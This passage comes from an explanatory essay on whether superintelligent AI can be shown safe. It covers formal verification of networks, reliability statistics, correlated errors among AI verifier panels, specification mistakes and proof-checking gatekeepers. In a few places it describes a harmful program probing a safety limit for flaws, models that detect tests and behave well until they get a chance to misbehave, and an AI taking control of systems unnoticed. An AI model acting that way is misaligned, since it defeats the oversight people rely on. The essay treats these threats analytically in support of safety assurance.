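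Rounding caused problems even in judging VNN-COMP. In earlier years the judges accepted counterexamples that violated a property only approximately, so one tool could be marked correct for proving a property and another for refuting the same property. In 2026, only an exact counterexample could count against another tool's proof.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The methods above treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. If people knew what algorithm a network had learned, they might write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, with about 8,300 parameters each, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They proved how often a network is right across all 16,777,216 possible inputs, rather than its robustness around one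 input.

They found that the networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to most. This allowed several kinds of proof, with these average results:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95% |
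| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 70% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of what the explanation leaves out | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof works because a network of this kind handles a list correctly if it handles certain simpler lists correctly, as Gross and colleagues showed. This proof takes about four million times less work than running the network on every input and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because the explanation describes the network only approximately. A proof has to assume that all the small unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way, which makes the bounds loose, as in the interval calculation.

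These errors also build up across layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how someone could in principle turn a crosscoder into a proof automatically. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe activity in many of the first network's layers using one shared set of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the most the layer could magnify it, then adds a new error. If each layer could double the error and added 0.01, the bound would be 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and more than 10 after ten. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful bounds within a single layer of one type, but none for the whole model.

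Explanations of language models may also be less reliable than they look. They often come from a simpler stand-in network that imitates part of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which replacing one word with a synonym changed the stand-in's main features for a sentence from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. In one layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive such rewordings, even after retraining the stand-in to be more faithful. Part of the problem was GPT-2 itself, since a single synonym replacement changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

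AI agents could do much of the work of finding explanations, as they already do with writing proofs about code. But Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't add up. If so, a superintelligent prover would have to write a very long proof, and NP-completeness doesn't guarantee that even this would be feasible.

### Whether to verify the network at all

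Hatfield-Dodds favors formal verification as one of several approaches, but he thinks its supporters overstate what it can do for AI. His first objection is that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about", and the record since 2024 mostly supports him. He also says that conclusions that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are completely irrelevant. This goes too far, because a proof about exact arithmetic is good evidence about a network that nobody has tampered with, though not a guarantee. Finally, he doubts that anyone could model the real world well enough for a safety proof to mean much, an objection that also applies to ordinary code.

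One reply is to extract readable code from the network and verify that. Nobody would have to prove that the code matches the network exactly, because people could run the code instead. Gross and colleagues mention one project that automatically turned very small recurrent networks into programs. But a language model may depend on millions of facts and rules of thumb that have no compact form, and a program containing all of them might be no easier to verify than the weights. Hatfield-Dodds doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The extracted program might therefore be verifiable but no longer superintelligent.

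The other reply is to leave the network unverified and check what it produces. This already works very well for mathematics and for code with a specification, as with the proofs about xv6. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software. But he argues that this can't replace work on the safety of general AI, because somebody will soon ask the tool which action a robot should take next and run it in a loop, which makes the tool an agent whose outputs are actions.

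Developers could still pass every action through a verified filter, like Jilk's governor or the dose limit on the drug pump. A filter may not be enough if harm comes from a long series of individually harmless commands, or if the output is advice. No program can reject a superintelligence's bad economic policies or subtly misleading answers the way a proof checker can reject its bad proofs.

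## What testing and reliability statistics can establish

People can run a program, count its failures and estimate how often it will fail in future. They can do this even where nobody can yet prove much, as with large trained networks or the quality of the advice a superintelligent program might give. Engineers have made such estimates for aircraft and nuclear plants for decades, and they know fairly precisely how much they can infer from a good record.

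### What a failure-free record shows

Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If λ is much larger than 1/t, this probability is tiny, so an observer who has seen no failures in t hours can rule out high rates. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate that would leave only a 5% chance of such a good record:

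e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3/t

If a program runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours, assuming the rate is constant. Critical systems on airliners are required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing, with the same confidence, would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

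The requirement is less excessive than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Running several copies at once shortens the test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

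Copies of an AI program are much cheaper than airliners, so a developer could run a million of them and collect three billion hours of operation in 125 days. But at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a million copies in constant use would have about nine such failures a year, so a superintelligent program might need a much stricter standard than an airliner.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a good record is to continue. They started from a prior (a belief held before seeing any evidence) that treats every failure rate as equally plausible. Updating this on t₀ failure-free hours, and averaging e^(−λt) over the result, gives:

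P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for one more year without failing, and a 10% chance of running for nine more.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually have some reason to trust what they have built. They then work out what someone would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must already have put that chance at about 46%, so the test raises it by only about four percentage points.

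Evidence that a program is free of bugs might come from the method that produced it. If a method has produced bug-free programs in all n of its n attempts, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Twenty successes give about 95%. This assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, which would be hard to argue for the first superintelligent program.

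### Finding and fixing bugs

Most tests reveal failures, and developers then fix the causes. The program improves, but more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimated average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken about 70 times that long.

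Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The ones that remain are hard to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six experimental programs to the level that a flight control system would need. Even on the generous assumption that the trend continued, the last bug that had to be found would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. Proof attempts have an advantage over testing because a proof fails at a faulty line whether the fault would show up every day or once in 5,000 years.

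A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. To be confident that it hasn't, anyone relying on testing alone must run the repaired program for a long time again. The problem is more serious for a trained network, because the usual repair is further training, which may change billions of weights and alter every part of the old program.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If one program can't be shown to be reliable enough, several used together might be. Engineers could have separate teams write programs to the same specification, run them all, and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

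Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

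Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one student forgot one of the possible orders when checking whether three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not think that the specification had caused these mistakes. They warned that their result might not extend to other problems, and that it did not show that voting is useless.

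Programs can fail on the same input even if their programmers share no misconceptions, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on one in a million. But the chance that both fail on a hard input is 1 in 100, so they both fail on one in 10,000 of all inputs, a hundred times as many.

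Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Using 23 models from several companies and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more of those 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. In the most common shared mistake, many agents computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller.

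Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures. Without it, their average would have been about 173, so the benefit over an ordinary program was modest.

More experiments could not establish that programs fail independently at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could watch for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the failures were independent and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

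### Panels of AI verifiers

A developer might ask several AI models to review a superintelligent program, its specification or its outputs, and trust whatever they all approve. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a fraction p of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a fraction

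p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second matters more as the verifiers get better:

| False claims each verifier accepts | Both accept, if independent | Both accept, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.003% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the second verifier catches at most 70% of the first one's errors, however accurate they both are.

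Correlations of about this size seem to be normal. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes of their internal activations from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim changed little, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. That rate depended more on how accurate the individual models were.

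In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

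These questions are a poor proxy for software verification. Many are ambiguous, and an answer counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 people. The panel also included models, such as GPT-4o, that are now well behind the best. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for a different task, labelling products for online shops, where 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

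Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

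A panel of models can catch some shared errors even when no one knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error. But if they both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. An AI trained to be consistent would mostly make errors that this check misses.

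Formal proof checkers are much more accurate than such panels, but two checkers accepted a false Lean proof in September 2026. A third reviewer of the same kind probably adds less than a different kind of evidence would.

### The probability of perfection

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) presents a way to combine statistics with proof. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no faults.

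The complex system, A, has a probability pA of failing on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when the reactor has to shut down. The simple system, B, is either perfect, meaning that it never fails to shut down the reactor when it should, or imperfect. The probability that B is imperfect is pB.

1. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if both systems fail, so A must fail and B must be imperfect.
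2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does.
3. B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design, so learning of it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
4. The probability that both systems fail is therefore at most pA × pB.

The third step doesn't work for two ordinary systems, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is hard and that the other system is likely to fail too.

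Testing can support a value for pA down to about one in 10,000. Evidence for a small pB comes from simplicity, careful analysis and especially formal proof. A proof alone doesn't make pB zero, since the specification may be wrong, so Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from correctness. A correct program meets its written requirements, whereas a perfect one never has a critical failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

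Assessors may also worry that both systems share a flaw, such as a misunderstanding of what counts as dangerous. If C is the probability of such a flaw, and the assessors assume that it would always be fatal, the bound becomes:

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

With C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², this comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Lowering pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ each would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about one in 100,000.

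A 2005 incident shows what C can consist of. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier, but that one could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate computer monitoring the fuel levels worked and raised alarms, but the designers had mistakenly set the warning system to ignore them unless both of the other computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

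For a superintelligent program, A could be the program itself and B a verified limit on its actions, like the dose limit on the drug pump. This would require no proof about A. But the third step assumes that A's failures are independent of B's flaws. A program with harmful goals might search B for flaws and act only if it found one. Multiplying the probabilities would then be invalid, and the only safe bound would be the smaller of the two, which in the example is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. Making B simple enough to have no flaws would matter far more than making A usually well-behaved.

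The possibility that a program has no faults also changes what a failure-free record can show. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation left out this possibility. Suppose an assessor thinks a program is equally likely to have no faults or to have one that appears once in 1,000 hours on average. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the probability of a fault falls from 50% to about one in 22,000. But if the suspected fault would appear only once in a million hours, the probability stays close to 50%. Testing can therefore make an assessor confident that a program has no faults only if the assessor has other grounds for ruling out very rare ones.

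### Ten thousand parts

The more parts a program has, the less likely it is to be free of errors. If a program has 10,000 parts, and each independently has one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. For that probability to reach 99%, the chance of an error in each part must be about one in a million.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic for voting, because programs that share an error can't correct one another, but it isn't optimistic when every part has to be right. Errors concentrated in a few programs leave more programs error-free than the same number of errors spread over many. If all 10,000 parts depended on one proof checker, and its soundness were the only doubt, the risk would be the same for 10,000 proofs as for one.

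Specifications don't share this advantage, because people can make a separate mistake in each one. If each of the 26,000 or so trusted lines behind the Signal proofs independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that none did would be about 77%.

### Whether the assumptions would hold

The 3/t limit applies only if the failure rate is constant. The program must stay the same, and so must its operational profile, which is the distribution of situations it meets in real use. The tests must also resemble that use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an ordinary operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

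The binary search in Java's standard library had a failure rate close to zero until people used it on lists of a billion elements. No amount of testing on shorter lists would have predicted the crash.

A superintelligent program would probably change its own operational profile. As people came to trust it, they would give it harder tasks and more authority, and its work might transform the economy it operated in. Its record from the first year might therefore be weak evidence of its reliability in the fifth. Some situations, such as a chance to take control of other systems unnoticed, might never arise in testing.

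The program would also keep changing. If developers replaced it every six months, even a million copies would need about four months to reach three billion hours, and by then people would have been relying on that version for most of its working life. Developers could apply the old record to a new version if they proved that it behaves identically in the relevant respects, but new versions are usually meant to behave differently.

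Simulations could provide the hours of testing before release, and could run faster than real time, but they would cover only situations that the developers had thought of, however many copies of the program ran. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that frontier models often suspect that they are in a test, so their behaviour in tests may not predict their behaviour elsewhere. If a program behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave, its failure rate isn't constant, and a longer record of good behaviour doesn't lower the upper limit on that rate.

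### Rare failures and single failures

For many purposes, a program can have bugs as long as its failures are rare enough. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. A superintelligent program that gave bad medical advice once in a million consultations might also save many lives, and ordinary statistics could establish that rate within weeks.

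Other harms are so severe that one would be too many. For these, the relevant risk is the chance that any copy fails at any time while the program is in use. Under the 3/t limit, showing with 95% confidence that this chance is below ε for the next T years takes 3T/ε years without a failure. To show that it is below one in 1,000 for the next decade, people would need 30,000 years without a failure. Running more copies doesn't shorten this time if the same number will be in use later, because the extra copies increase the future risk by the same factor as the evidence.

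The assurance from a probability of perfection doesn't shrink as demands accumulate. A program that fails on one demand in 100,000 will fail about ten times in a million demands, but a program with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many demands it meets. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives this lifetime freedom from failure as one of the two main uses of the idea. Still, a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe would be far too high, and even the most optimistic probability of perfection that Littlewood and Rushby considered credible leaves a one in 10,000 chance that the program is imperfect.

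Airliners have flown for decades with software that nobody could show in advance to be good enough. Their certification rules require good engineering practice rather than a numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Rushby think the record has since justified this approach. But aircraft makers built up that record gradually, and investigators could learn from failures that each killed at most a few hundred people.

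Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the wider system so that no program in it has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow claims that safety software had a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A superintelligent program could work under similar limits wherever something simpler can stop it in time, as a hard-wired circuit can stop a reactor. Where nothing else could stop it, its developers would have to rely on evidence that it was perfect, which no feasible amount of testing could provide by itself.

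## Whether the right specification can be written

A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't help if the specification is wrong, and a proof checker can't detect that error. Recent projects show how easily people and AI agents get specifications wrong, even for programs far simpler than a superintelligent one.

### Errors in the xv6 specifications

The crash-safety theorem for xv6 was meant to show that the file system stays consistent if the power fails. At one stage, the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as the crash had left it. This made the theorem vacuous, because under that assumption no crash could do lasting damage. Kaashoek and Zeldovich missed the agents' note about the assumption because it was one point in a long list that they hadn't read in full. By the end of the project, the agents' notes came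 to about 165,000 lines.

A reader has a lot to check in a final theorem. The statement of the console theorem depends on 630 definitions (4,627 lines) and about 21,000 lines of the official processor model. That is far less than the 1.6 million lines of Rocq in the whole project, but the 4,627 lines alone are more than two-thirds as long as the kernel.

Writing a specification can also reveal bugs that a safety proof would miss. The bug in the command to kill process number 0 broke none of the kernel's invariants, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it only because the command's specification looked so strange.

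### How well language models write specifications

Developers who use AI to write their programs and proofs will be tempted to have it write the specifications too. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the models received a description and a correct Python solution, and had to write a specification in Rocq.

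A language model checked each specification by trying to prove that the specification accepted the correct outputs in about 756 tests per problem, and then that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs. A specification passed if the model proved that it accepted all the correct outputs and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones.

| Model | Specifications Rocq could read | Specifications that passed |
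|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 1% |

These scores probably understate how good the specifications were. Experts had written and reviewed their own specifications for all 164 problems, and only 30% of those passed when the same model wrote the proofs. So many failures reflect weak proving rather than bad specifications. The models are also at least a year old, and AI has since become much better at writing proofs.

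Every specification that passed the tests on correct outputs also passed the tests on wrong ones. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the specifications were strict enough, because a prover that often fails may also fail to show that a specification is too permissive. The models also had a correct solution to work from, whereas in practice nobody knows whether a program is correct before verifying it.

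In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this more realistic case. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 903 gave wrong answers. They gave models, including GPT-5.5, the requirement and a program without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote a specification, and an automatic verifier checked the program against it. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make the verification fail.

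A small example shows what can happen instead. Suppose the requirement is to return the largest number in a non-empty list, and the program is:

```
largest(list):
    m := 0
    for each x in list:
        if x > m:  m := x
    return m
```

For the list [−3, −5] the program returns 0, which isn't in the list. Whether verification reveals the bug depends on the specification:

| Specification | Result of verification |
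|---|---|
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Succeeds, because the specification is too weak |
| The result is the largest of 0 and the numbers in the list | Succeeds, because the specification copies the bug |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | Fails, and so reveals the bug |

Wang and colleagues found that models wrote some specifications that were too weak and others that copied the program's bug. Asking a model to work out what the requirement implied before it saw the code did not fully solve the problem. The specifications were also worse at predicting whether a program met its requirement than a model that reasoned about the code in ordinary language.

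Testing a specification on examples can miss a different kind of error. Many specifications have a precondition P, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Q, which describes the acceptable outputs. For a program C, the theorem is:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds.

In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one. But its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle, so a proof would have shown nothing about those inputs. They built this example deliberately, so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake. The vacuous xv6 theorem had a similar flaw, because it assumed that a computer gets a new disk after a crash, which doesn't happen in reality. Verifiers can guard against such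 errors by checking separately that the situations they care about satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

### Translating ordinary language into Lean

Mathematicians have the same problem with autoformalization, in which AI translates their work into a formal language. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem to be correct, but conclude that it doesn't confirm the argument in OpenAI's paper.

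One step in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. For a second step, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof can't show the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

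They also give a simpler example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but this did not confirm the original argument. An AI that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it has no reason to preserve a faulty step.

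This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, because the Lean proof is enough. It matters more for a specification, because someone has to translate the statement itself. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm, even one that could solve the halting problem, can always determine whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation.

One example defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is true of any number r, but r exists only if n does, and no algorithm can determine for every equation whether n exists. If it doesn't, a faithful translator should refuse to translate the statement.

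Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Lean's mathematical library defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. A careless translation can therefore set n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean will accept the proof.

Like Rice's theorem, this result is about a method that must handle every case. Someone writing a single specification can avoid the problem by requiring a proof that everything it mentions exists. But default values like this can easily cause mistakes in practice. Lean also defines division by zero as 0. If a specification requires errors divided by logged hours to be at most 1/1,000, a system that logged no hours would satisfy it, however many errors it made.

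Having other AI systems check the translations doesn't reliably fix this. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized, and couldn't find any formalized statement without a fatal error.

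### Four questions about a Lean proof

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests four questions to ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a proof. He sets them out in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

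A computer can answer the last three, though it may need to be a large one. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

People have to check that a formal specification says what they meant. Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In the proof assistant Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it.

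Some statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is right.

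For the classification of finite simple groups, it is reasonable to infer from a successful proof that the definitions are right, because most mistakes in them would make the theorem false. If someone defined one of the listed groups incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, and no valid proof could exist. But this inference often fails for safety specifications. If a theorem states that a program never causes harm, leaving something out of the definition of harm makes the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof is little evidence that the definition is right.

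Lean code may also prove less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts about 290 results that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's review of its own 26 Lean files, using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

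### From sorting a list to harming no one

"Sorts the list" is easy to formalize. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification. But the complete specification is only two lines long, and anyone can test it on a few examples.

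"Harms no one" is much harder to specify. Suppose a program outputs the command "open valve 3". Whether this harms anyone depends on what is in the pipe, where it leads and who is standing nearby, and the program's code determines none of these. A proof would need a definition of harm and a model of the world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a general framework that combines the world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

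Let ε be the largest probability of harm that the verifier allows for any single action. Over N actions, the total probability of harm is at most Nε, according to the model. With ε at one in a billion, a million actions carry a risk of at most one in 1,000. But the model may be wrong. If δ is the probability that it is wrong in some way that matters, the limit becomes:

δ + Nε

With δ at 1%, the limit is 1.1%, and a better prover could not bring it below 1%. Once ε is small enough, the evidence for the world model therefore matters more than the proof.

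The xv6 project gives some idea of how hard it is to get a model right. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their model of a computer, 77 test cases revealed 35 discrepancies. Most didn't affect the kernel. One of the more serious was that the model's disk carried out requests in the order it received them, whereas the emulated disk could reorder them. The researchers changed the model to allow any order, which meant updating the proofs about the disk driver.

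People design computers and write manuals for them, but nobody has a manual for a city or an immune system. A world model of either would therefore probably contain many more mistakes than a model of a computer, and testing it would be slower and sometimes dangerous.

However, the correction to the disk model shows that a model can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that might happen. A model that allows requests to finish in any order is less precise than the original, but it is true of more disks, and a theorem about it covers all of them. A model that allows too much, though, makes every action look dangerous. If a biological model allowed any new molecule to be lethal, no verifier could approve a new drug.

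### Checking actions instead of minds

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI that is smarter than people. They don't think people need to understand how such an AI works, since even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible. They propose to build the limits into the machines the AI would need. Secure hardware would run only programs that came with a proof that they met its rules, and devices that act on the physical world would check requests the same way before carrying them out.

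This takes advantage of the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The superintelligent program does the hard work of finding a plan and proving that it is safe, and a small, verified checker decides whether to allow it:

```
gatekeeper(plan, proof):
    if proof shows that plan meets the specification:  carry out plan
    else:                                              use the safe default
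```

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues can work like this too. A verifier could in principle prove something about the whole AI system, but that is currently infeasible for a large neural network, so it could check each output instead. The safe default might be a simple controller that engineers already trust, such as one that shuts down a reactor. Some systems have no safe default. An aircraft's autopilot can't simply stop, so the verifier would also have to prove that the backup could take over from any state the AI might leave the aircraft in.

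The UK agency ARIA based its Safeguarded AI programme on this idea. In the programme's original design, AI would help experts write world models and specifications, and a gatekeeper built from these would control what more powerful AI systems could do in areas such as energy. ARIA also funds Keystone, the project by Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to verify the software that runs language models. In 2026 Donaldson was still describing plans for it rather than results. Keystone's specification doesn't have to define harm, which is the hardest part of the problem.

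### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that people shouldn't expect strong guarantees about AI in the physical world any time soon. Proofs require complete sets of rules to deduce from, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have such rules for the systems that matter. Biologists can't derive a new virus's effects on the human body from axioms, so nobody can prove that the virus is harmless.

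Dickson also points out that even perfect rules would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in the data can double every two days, which makes it about 1,000 times as large after 20 days. A verifier could start from a range of possible conditions instead of exact measurements, but the range would grow in the same way until it allowed almost any outcome.

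His objection about tampering applies even to systems that people understand well. Anyone can use their own computer to check a proof about code. But a proof about a machine applies only if the machine matches its description, and somebody has to inspect the machine to find out. The machine might also change after the inspection. For example, an attacker could replace a sensor, and the gatekeeper would then approve actions based on false readings.

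These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove that a superintelligent program harms no one, but they don't rule out narrower guarantees. Supporters of verification have also sometimes promised less than their language suggested. In MIRI's 2013 article on mathematical proofs, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, acknowledged that the phrase "provably friendly" AI could make people think MIRI expected certainty, and explained that MIRI had never meant that.

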